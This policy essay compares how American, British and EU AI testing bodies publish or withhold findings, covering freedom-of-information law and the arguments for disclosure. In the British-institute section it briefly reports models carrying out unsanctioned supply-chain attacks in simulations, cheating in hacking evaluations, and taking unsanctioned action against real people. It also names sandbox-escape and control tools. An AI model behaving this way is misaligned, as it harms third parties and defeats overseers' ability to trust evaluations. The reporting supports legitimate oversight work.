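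In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, for the specific justification for blocking the centre's reports (Khanna, 2026). He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, because it had reportedly left such results out of its latest evaluations. The centre's September 2025 report on DeepSeek covered censorship, but its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro did not. The June instruction cannot explain that omission, because the centre published the V4 Pro report a month before Executive Order 14409.

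Khanna set a deadline of 1 September, but no reply to him, Budd or the five senators appears to be public. According to ABC News, the Associated Press sent the White House specific questions about the centre in November and received a general statement about the president's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a forthcoming report on AI risks from his science advisers. In Bovens's terms, several members of a forum have asked for an explanation, and the officials have faced no visible consequence for not giving one.

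### Independence and secrecy

Critics of the halt soon also worried about the centre's independence. A testing body has institutional independence to the extent that its own staff decide what to test, how to test it and what the results mean, and no politician or company can change their conclusions. This is separate from secrecy, which concerns who may read those conclusions. An independent body could send officials honest classified reports for years without publishing any, and a body that publishes every week could still lack independence if its press office removes the awkward results first.

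The June instruction, as reported, restricted what the centre could publish. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered one of its findings.

There is better evidence that the centre's leaders are easy to remove. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna's letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one passage and a White House ousting in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting director since Fall left. An acting director with another full-time job is not in a strong position to resist an instruction from the White House.

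In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story in The Information, a technology news site, about a more formal change: three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. A senior Commerce official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

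If that last detail is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he reportedly told it in June to stop publishing, so the order came from one of its managers rather than from a rival office. But the detail comes from one unnamed official, and the three people who were due to move are also unnamed.

The two former officials instead described an informal reporting arrangement to the Associated Press in November. The AP withheld their names to protect current staff. The two stories describe a change in the same direction but differ on how formal it was, and neither shows whether the three officials have moved.

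Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The worry is reasonable because the people who receive the findings would also have power over the testers' jobs. Outsiders would struggle to spot a softened finding, since they rarely see the original.

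Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, shows why that appealed. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the export controls took the model offline, but the test results apparently had little influence on the decision. Nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

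Both readings could turn out to be right, since staff might gain influence over decisions while losing some freedom to publish or to reach unwelcome conclusions. So far there is little public evidence that they have gained influence. The centre's regular budget had not grown by November, and the extra money that Transformer describes, a $10 million loan spread over two years, predates the reported move. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. That would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but would not by itself give staff a right to publish.

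### What Britain publishes

The British institute is also close to the head of its government. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. It has nevertheless kept publishing. Its list of posts has 18 entries from mid-June to late October 2026, several of which give results for named models.

One of these, from September, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. Earlier in the year the institute had published its tests of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute published these unwelcome or sensitive results about leading American products while depending on their developers for access.

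The institute also publishes summaries of its testing as a whole. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations to describe for a general reader where AI development was heading. Such a report can combine many tests, including some that the institute might not be free to describe individually, but readers learn less about any single model.

Trends can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026 the institute found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

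The institute's open-source tools let outsiders do some of the testing. Besides Inspect, it has released ControlArena, for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an AI agent can break out of its sandbox. A newer tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. Anyone can check these methods for faults, but a public benchmark is also easier for developers to train on.

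The institute has been fairly open about its own failures too. In July it disclosed that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It later published an incident report on AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test. It then published posts on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

It still withholds a good deal. When it published its first technical results, in May 2024, it did not name the models. Its summary of its attacks on companies' internal monitors in July 2026 refers only to "frontier AI companies". It does not publish a full list of its tests, so readers cannot tell whether the named results are typical or are the ones developers minded least.

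### What the comparison can show

When both institutes publish their results, readers can check one against the other. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute reached the same conclusion after its own analysis of the model's performance on short, self-contained hacking tasks. The two work closely together and may share some methods, so their agreement is not fully independent, but it is more reassuring than either result alone. Readers cannot make this check for CAISI's unpublished work.

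The British record also shows that an institute can publish awkward results about named American models without losing all its access to them. Anthropic left the British institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, but reports attributed this to a White House request and a testing incident, not to anger about a publication. Companies may still have withheld smaller things that outsiders would never hear about, such as an early version of a model or a few extra days of testing.

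It is harder to judge whether publishing makes an institute more effective. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and the American centre with none, in the safety documents for their mid-2026 models. But the British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The American centre may also have sent its findings through classified channels, or the companies may have chosen not to mention them.

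The two bodies also have different jobs. The American centre has to defend its own country's companies against foreign rules, while the British institute mostly tests models from companies based in another country. A British minister has less to lose from an embarrassing report on an American model than an American official does. But an American company can more easily stop cooperating with a foreign government than with its own.

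Comparing the American centre before and after June 2026 would avoid most of these differences, but there is very little to compare because the centre had published nothing mainly about an American model in the eighteen months before that.

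## What the law allows governments to withhold

Anyone can request an unpublished test report, or the text of an agreement between an institute and a company, under a freedom of information law. These laws presume that official records are open, then list exceptions. Legislators wrote most of the exceptions long before governments tested AI models, so officials and judges have to fit records from these partnerships into older categories.

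### How an American request works

In the United States, anyone may request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) by describing them in writing. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide. A journalist or campaign group with urgent news to report can ask for expedited processing, which moves the request up the queue. The agency must decide whether to grant this within ten calendar days. If part of a record is exempt, the agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. A requester who is refused can appeal to the agency and then sue.

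A U.S. District Court in Colorado summarised the rules: the judge considers the agency's refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and expects the agency to justify withholding the records. The rule on narrow reading has been less secure since the Supreme Court held in 2019 that exemptions deserve a "fair reading". The agency usually has to supply a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case. The index describes each withheld record and gives the exemption claimed for it, so that the requester can contest the withholding of records they have not seen.

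US agencies are often slow to answer Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026) reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to complete a simple request.

FOIA also does not cover the president's closest staff. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) accepts requests but, according to its *Science* page, does not process them for the separate White House Office. If the American centre's three senior officials make their reported move to the White House, FOIA would still cover their records if they joined OSTP, but not if they joined the White House Office.

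### The American exemptions

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them bear most on the institutes' partnerships.

Exemption 1 protects classified information. The agency must show that an authorised official properly classified the record under the president's order on classification, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Judges seldom second-guess that prediction of damage, but the order forbids officials to classify a record to hide a breach of the law or avoid embarrassment. A detailed method for getting weapons advice out of a model would easily qualify, while withholding the start date of a partnership would be harder to justify.

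Under Exemption 3, agencies apply secrecy rules from other statutes. Such a statute must either leave officials no choice about withholding or set particular criteria for it. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also explicitly cite the exemption.

Companies rely most on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For 45 years, most courts asked whether disclosure would probably cause the owner substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in June 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required.

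An AI developer can meet this test easily, since it already keeps most details of its unreleased models private and can ask the testers to promise confidentiality. But the exemption covers only information the government obtained from outside. It would cover a developer's description of its safeguards, but would cover an institute's own finding that those safeguards failed only to the extent that the finding revealed something the developer had supplied in confidence.

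Exemption 5 covers letters and memos within or between agencies that the government would not have to hand over in a lawsuit. It protects legal advice, communications with the president and close advisers, and the drafts and opinions officials produce before a decision. The protection for drafts and opinions does not usually extend to the decision itself, because courts have long held that agencies may not keep a body of secret law. The protection for presidential communications is wider and can cover final documents.

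Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold a record that fits an exemption only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. This foreseeable-harm rule has the most effect on records of internal deliberation, where judges expect agencies to explain the harm from releasing particular records and not just repeat that officials need to speak freely. Judges have disagreed about what the rule adds to Exemption 4. Some require a likely commercial harm, which restores part of the harm requirement the Supreme Court removed in 2019.

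### Research under a CRADA

The statute that authorises cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) gives their records extra protection. Federal laboratories may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that a partner supplies, and this ban has no time limit. A laboratory may also protect the results of the joint research for up to five years after producing them, if they would have counted as confidential business information had the partner supplied them.

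The five-year rule covers an agency's own findings, which Exemption 4 does not. If NIST staff had discovered a commercially damaging fault in a partner's model in May 2026, NIST could have kept the finding from requesters until May 2031. That is a long time in this field, given that ChatGPT did not exist in May 2021.

The rule allows NIST to withhold such results but does not require it to, so NIST could release them earlier, subject to any promises it made to the partner. The rule protects research information and does not clearly cover an agreement's ordinary terms, such as its length or who may publish. It can apply to the work of NIST's AI consortium, whose members sign CRADAs. NIST has not disclosed the legal form of its 2026 agreements with developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule also applies to the most important tests, which are done under those agreements.

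### The unpublished framework and GOLD EAGLE

Nobody seems to have tested these rules in court on an institute's agreement with a developer. The closest case concerns two programmes that the Trump administration set up under Executive Order 14409.

By the start of August 2026, officials had finished the voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models, but they did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the framework was supposed to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks. It was also supposed to identify the "trusted partners", the organisations that may use a new model before its general release. A day later, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) added that the government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs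 of who used them, and that officials from several offices would take part in reviews.

According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers made that question more pressing. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished framework left unresolved.

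The other programme, GOLD EAGLE, is a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. The White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched it on 14 July 2026 to decide which flaws are most urgent and coordinate repairs with companies. Participation is voluntary, and the White House did not name any participants or publish their terms.

The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats. When the clearinghouse opened, that protection was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. A senior official said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension.

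### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, sent the same letter, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), to four bodies: OSTP, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The group asked for the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, and, for each programme, the companies involved and the legal authority behind it.

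The American testing centre, which is in a different part of the Commerce Department, was not one of the four, and the group did not ask for the centre's agreements with developers. The case therefore cannot settle whether the public may read those agreements, but the government would probably withhold them under the same exemptions it has relied on here.

None of the four agencies agreed to expedite the request. In a 17 August email that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court, ONCD said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". OSTP asked for the request to be sent again by other means, possibly because it refuses requests sent as email attachments. Within ten days, neither the Treasury nor the Commerce bureau had answered the request for expedited processing.

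The group sued all four on 1 September in the federal court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says it wanted the unclassified rules, not the classified benchmarks. The ordinary 20-working-day limit still had a few days left, so the group's strongest complaint at that point was about delay. It asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and release the records by the end of the month. Several outsiders filed statements about how the secrecy affected them.

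The dispute over classification began in the same filings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the president's order classified only the benchmarking used to decide which models are covered, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. Its lawyers could also cite an unnamed White House official who told Axios in August that being "unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast something to everyone.

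Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also filed a request, separate from Protect Democracy's. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) quotes him calling final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework.

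Within two weeks of the lawsuit, OSTP released a first set of 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. It kept its requests for the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that companies had received, and the legal authority for both programmes, and asked for documents identifying the trusted partners instead of lists of participating companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the government reached an agreement with the group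 that month but then declined to produce the key documents.

### The October refusal

ONCD refused on 30 October in a letter on behalf of all four bodies. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all in full. Protect Democracy posted the letter and Vaughn index on its website, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises them.

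| Records | Length | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1 record, 7 pages | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 1 record, 7 pages | 24 May | 5 |
| Emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners had clearance | 28 records, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

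In the emails, the government told developers which trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model before release. According to its justification in the index, it derived the names from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received "for national security purposes". So companies appear to submit lists of customers, and the government replies with the approved names. It had begun doing this by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before OpenAI and Anthropic announced limited releases.

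The government identified only the draft order as a record of the legal authority for the two programmes. An unsigned draft cannot give anyone authority. The government may have found no separate legal opinion, or may have relied on legal advice within the draft, which ONCD had discussed with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the search may have missed them.

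The government's case for withholding is strongest for the draft order. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and includes discussion with government lawyers, so it fits Exemption 5 well.

Exemption 4 also gives the government a reasonable case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. Since 2019, the test has mainly required that a business customarily keep the information private, and businesses commonly keep customer lists private. The case would be weaker for a partner whose early access the developer had already announced. The government could also argue that publishing the names would show hackers where to look for a powerful model. But neither argument obviously covers every line of 28 messages, and a few of those lines could show whether British testers were ever on a list.

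Of the three, the framework is the hardest to justify withholding in full. Under the long-standing order on classification, officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. Classification after the request might reconcile the October claim with the "unclassified" remark in August, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The letter's warning of "grave damage" to national security is close to, but does not match, the usual wording for top-secret material, "exceptionally grave damage".

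The other two exemptions claimed for the framework also have problems. For Exemption 3, the government cites the 2015 cybersecurity act, whose secrecy rule protects threat indicators and defensive measures that others share with the government. The framework is a set of rules that the government wrote itself, so it doesn't fit easily into either category. Exemption 5 would normally protect a draft, but the document is dated one day before the framework was due, and officials reportedly finished on time, so it may well be the final version.

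The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. In 2013 a judge in the same Washington court rejected a similar claim over a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the directive had circulated well beyond the president's advisers. Companies have apparently seen the framework, which makes the government's claim even harder to defend.

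If the framework describes where the government stores unreleased models or who can access them, a judge may well let the government withhold those passages. To withhold all seven pages, the government has to argue that no meaningful part can be released separately. The public does not know what the pages contain, and the government would normally submit sworn statements to support its claims before a judge ruled. No ruling on the exemptions appears to be public as of early December 2026.

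### Britain

Requests about the UK institute go to its parent department, now the Cabinet Office. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the department normally has 20 working days to confirm whether it holds the information and release it, though it may take longer to weigh the public interest. It can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600. A requester who is dissatisfied with the response can ask for an internal review, complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

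Some British exemptions are absolute. The others are qualified, which means officials must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

| Ground | Legal test | Must officials weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Secrecy is required to safeguard national security | Yes |
| International relations | Disclosure would be likely to harm relations with another state, or that state supplied the information in confidence | Yes |
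| Ongoing research | A continuing research programme is due to lead to a published report, and disclosure would be likely to harm the programme or certain people or bodies involved | Yes |
| Information given in confidence | Someone else supplied it, and disclosure would be a breach of confidence for which they could sue | No, but courts consider the public interest when deciding whether there is a breach |
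| Commercial interests | It is a trade secret, or disclosure would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

A separate absolute exemption covers information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies. It could apply to tests that the institute runs with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, even if the results seem harmless.

There seems to be no public record of an answered request for the institute's company or research agreements, or of a decision by the Information Commissioner on such a request. If someone requested the institute's unpublished research memorandum with Google DeepMind, the department could not easily claim that the company had supplied the whole text in confidence. In a 2006 case about Ryanair's deal with Derry's airport, a tribunal decided that the terms of a concluded contract generally belong to both sides and are not information that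 one obtained from the other. The same reasoning should apply to a memorandum, although it is not a contract.

The department would probably have to rely on commercial interests or national security instead, which would require it to weigh the public interest. Its case for withholding the ordinary terms would be fairly weak, because the government published its broader memorandum with the same company at about the same time. It would have a stronger case for redacting a passage on how the company protects an unreleased model.

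Officials answering a request for test results would have to separate what the developer supplied from what the institute produced. Technical details from the developer could be confidential, but the institute's own scores are not information obtained from the developer. The research exemption might protect those scores while staff were writing them up, but if the test was finished and nobody planned to publish it, officials would need another ground for withholding them.

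The exemption for international relations would be relevant to the memorandum with Australia. Britain could ask Australia whether it objected to release, and a firm objection would strengthen the case for withholding it. But Australia has already published its similar agreement with Canada, so it would be hard to argue that the standard terms are sensitive.

The Freedom of Information Act covers the UK institute. Parliament could have excluded it, as it did in 2022 with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of ambitious research. The argument for excluding the agency was that requests would burden a small body.

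### The European Union

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so requests for its documents fall under Regulation 1049/2001. Any EU citizen, and any person or company based in the EU, has a right to apply. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15. If the Commission refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

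The EU's access-to-documents regulation requires refusal if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, regardless of the public interest in disclosure. British law is less strict, because officials must weigh the public interest even when national security is at stake. The EU regulation also protects commercial interests, investigations and unfinished decisions, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission must release the parts of a document that no exception covers.

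Article 78 of the EU's AI Act adds a duty of confidentiality for the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, among other things, and may ask companies only for data they strictly need. The duty matters more for the AI Office than it would for the British institute, because the Office can compel companies to provide information. People can still request documents, and the Commission must justify any refusal under the 2001 regulation. EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole files on mergers and state aid are confidential, but do not seem to have decided whether the same presumption applies to files under the AI Act.

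Article 78 still allows European authorities to issue warnings and exchange information with each other. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The British and American institutes are not regulators, so they probably could not receive a company's information this way, even though they belong to the same International Network as the AI Office.

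## Arguments for fuller public reporting, tested

Governments can usually publish far more than the law requires. Advocates of fuller reporting rely mainly on four arguments. Each combines a principle with a prediction that publication will bring some benefit, and the prediction is usually harder to defend.

### Accountability

1. Officials who influence which AI models the public can use should answer for how they do it.
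2. Nobody outside government can judge their conduct without seeing what they tested, found and decided.
3. If this information is public, somebody with the power to demand answers and impose consequences will use it.
4. Governments should therefore publish it.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) makes this argument bluntly. The group accuses the administration of using regulation to set companies against each other and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted how their technology could be used. It concludes that officials have not earned the public's "blind trust".

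Few people would dispute that officials should answer for such decisions, but it is much less certain that anyone will make them. Publication doesn't by itself create a forum, in Bovens's sense, to question them. In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the American political scientist Jonathan Fox calls transparency "clear" if it reveals how an institution actually behaves, and "opaque" if the information is unreliable or reveals little about conduct. Accountability is soft if an institution only has to answer for what it did, and hard if it also faces sanctions or has to put things right. Clear transparency may be enough for soft accountability, but hard accountability also needs other institutions with the power and the will to act. Publicity works partly by shaming officials, so it has little effect on those who feel no shame.

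The blanked-out pages that the White House science office released in September 2026 are an obvious example of opaque transparency. The American centre's reports on Chinese models are harder to classify. They describe the models clearly but reveal nothing about how officials treat American companies or who asked for a launch to be delayed. More reports of the same kind would not provide that information.

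A published report can still reach people with power. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped that CAISI's first report on DeepSeek would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek's models from government devices. He had introduced the bill seven months earlier, so the report helped him argue for something he already wanted. The report also covered faults in a Chinese company's products rather than the conduct of officials, which is the subject of the accountability argument.

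The export controls of June 2026 are a better test. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a small company that was building drafting software for lawyers with one of the two Anthropic models that went offline. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) recounts that Legion sued the government on 23 June, the government withdrew its order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. This forum had real power because a court can overturn an order, and Legion could use it because the order was public knowledge. But the government was also negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and no judge ruled, so the lawsuit may have made no difference.

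The argument therefore supports some disclosures much better than others. A court or committee can do much more with a record of who made a decision, on what evidence and under which legal power, than with another table of benchmark scores. The lack of an effective forum today is a poor reason for secrecy, because a later committee could still use the records.

### Scientific quality

1. Governments act on their institutes' test results, so the results should be right.
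2. If an institute publishes its methods, outsiders can criticise them and repeat the tests.
3. Criticism leads the institute to correct its mistakes, or at least gives readers a more accurate picture.
4. Institutes should therefore publish their methods and results.

Budd used part of this argument when asking the White House to let the centre publish. Jake Taylor, a physicist and former White House official, has called for public, standardised tools for testing AI. Taylor was responsible for establishing CAISI, according to *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The House members who wrote to NIST in 2023 had a related worry about AI safety research that outsiders had not reviewed.

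The centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good test of the argument because its main finding, that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, was specific enough for outsiders to dispute. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that most of the gap came from three of the nine benchmarks, each of which had a problem. The hacking score was an estimate, PortBench was private, and the centre had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

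They also thought the test set-up was too simple. The centre gave each model a basic way to run commands and a fixed budget of text, but developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools, so a model might do better in real use than in the test. Brand wrote most of the criticism. Lambert agreed that the benchmarks were imperfect but thought the closed models' real lead was larger than Brand believed.

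Readers can partly check the complaint about the three benchmarks, because CAISI published its weighting. It weighted five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, and software had two. If CAISI applied this rule to only the nine benchmarks in the report, the three disputed ones carried half the total weight. That may be reasonable, because every model scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so those tests do little to show which model is ahead.

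Other researchers' estimates of the gap varied. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, it put the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The centre read DeepSeek's data as showing a two-month gap, which made the disagreement look bigger than it was.

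*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, offers a likely explanation for much of the spread. Using 17 benchmarks, they found that downloadable models were eight to ten months behind closed models on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. They suspected that developers had trained on the public questions, perhaps by accident. They published their data and code, and warned that some private benchmarks could exaggerate the gap. For instance, companies with closed models may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions, because evaluators send them through those companies' servers.

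The eight-month estimate fits these figures fairly well. The centre's claim that the gap is widening is less secure. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts it with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap has stayed roughly constant. The WeirdML team, like the centre, found that the gap had grown since January 2025.

Outside criticism can also be wrong. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the centre's September 2025 report a political "hit piece". Hartford makes AI models with few restrictions and so has a stake in the reputation of downloadable models. Hartford's complaint that nobody could reproduce results from private benchmarks is fair, but Hartford also accused the centre of leaving out other downloadable models. The report had included OpenAI's gpt-oss, and anyone could check this because the report was public.

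It is harder to show that criticism improved the centre's work. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI no longer listed ARC-AGI-2, and it added a public hacking benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon. It also used the developer's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and noted that scores were 5–10% lower without it. These changes partly address Brand and Lambert's criticisms, but the centre did not explain them or credit anyone, and may already have planned them. PortBench is still private, and the in-depth description that the centre promised in May does not seem to have appeared.

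Publication has given readers a more accurate picture, though nobody can show that it led the centre to correct anything. The benefit depends on how much an institute publishes. If the centre had published only the headline eight-month figure, outsiders could not have worked out the weighting or identified the three benchmarks that mattered most.

### Capture

1. An institute needs companies' goodwill to test their unreleased models.
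2. An institute that needs a company's goodwill may soften its findings about that company, or not publish them.
3. If the terms and funding of the partnership are public, readers can allow for this.
4. Governments should therefore publish the terms and funding.

Araujo and colleagues reported that critics of the first institutes had this worry by 2024. Some of the American centre's critics now have a similar worry about the White House. There is plenty of evidence that institutes depend on companies, including the centre's GLM-5.2 assessment, which compares a Chinese model with several American ones. Staff downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on their own servers without needing anything from its developer. For the American models, they used versions with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the companies' cooperation.

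The centre thus depends on the American companies, but none of its reports since 2024 has been mainly about their models. It writes regularly about Chinese companies whose help it doesn't need. Capture by the American companies would produce this pattern, but so would the AI Action Plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models.

No public evidence shows that an institute has softened a finding to please a company. CAISI still published some results for strong American models after the June instruction. An appendix to its GLM-5.2 assessment gives named scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though none for the models that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced that month. These scores are weak evidence of CAISI's independence, because the American models mostly beat the Chinese one. Britain's institute gave stronger evidence of its own independence by publishing unwelcome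 results about OpenAI. To prove softening, an outsider would need something like the draft and final versions of one report, or an independent test of the same model with a noticeably worse result.

Pressure can also come from an institute's own government. When the first DeepSeek report came out, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates". But according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, the centre had described its results in the report as preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" in its measurements, and did not claim that any model was superior in general. Because the full text was public, readers could see how far Lutnick had gone beyond it.

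The premise that readers can allow for a conflict of interest once they know about it is also doubtful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the volunteers knew about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. These volunteers discounted the advice too little and ended up worse off than those who had not been told.

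The experiment suggests that it isn't enough to publish a list of funders and leave readers to adjust for it, although a government laboratory is not much like a student guessing at coins, and its staff have professional reputations to protect. Some terms of an institute's agreements would be more useful to publish than others. For example, if readers learned that an agreement let a company edit the institute's reports, they would know to look for a second opinion. At present they cannot find out whether any agreement allows this.

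### Reliance

1. Businesses, journalists and other governments have to plan around official decisions about AI models.
2. They plan badly if they cannot see the rules and evidence behind those decisions.
3. Publishing the rules and evidence would let them plan better.
4. Governments should therefore publish them.

Three witnesses made this argument in sworn statements that Protect Democracy filed with its lawsuit on 1 September 2026. They wanted the White House to disclose its framework for reviewing new models, not the American centre's test reports. All three stated that they were not paid for their evidence and took no position on what AI policy should be, but each stands to benefit from disclosure.

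Tom Chavez is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that starts and invests in AI companies. Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, described building data businesses under strict European and American privacy laws. Those laws were public, so companies could design their products to comply, and some new companies existed only to help others do so. Chavez saw no way to do the same under rules that only the government and its chosen participants could read. Chavez thought the secrecy also favoured established companies, because a start-up has no government-relations department and no seat at the meetings.

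Chavez has a commercial interest, since super{set}'s companies build on the leading models and compete with firms that may have seen the rules. The statement also gives few examples of lost business. Chavez complained that secrecy was severely hampering a new product for choosing between AI models, but did not name a company that super{set} had decided not to start. Super{set} was about to finance two new AI companies and form a third. That fits Chavez's complaint about having to decide without enough information, but it is weaker evidence that investment has stopped.

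Justin Hendrix, who edits the non-profit news site Tech Policy Press, said that without the framework's text, reporters have to rely on anonymous sources and on officials' descriptions of documents no journalist has seen. They cannot tell readers which companies are taking part or check whether access has gone to the administration's friends, though Hendrix was careful not to allege that it had. Hendrix has a professional interest in the records, which the site planned to report on as soon as they came out. The site had already published at least five articles on the subject, so secrecy had not prevented coverage, but several of the articles were largely about how little anyone knew.

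Rothrock gave the most concrete account of harm. Anthropic had to act on ninety minutes' notice, and Rothrock discovered the loss of Claude Fable 5 while developing four large projects. Access returned 18 days later. Legion then had to consider moving some of its few engineers from product development to backup systems, without knowing whether another shutdown was likely. Its other developers were in Canada, so a new restriction on foreign nationals would affect them directly. Rothrock denied that the company had any financial interest in the lawsuit. That may be true in the narrow sense that Legion stood to win no money, but most of the statement is about how the records would help it make business decisions.

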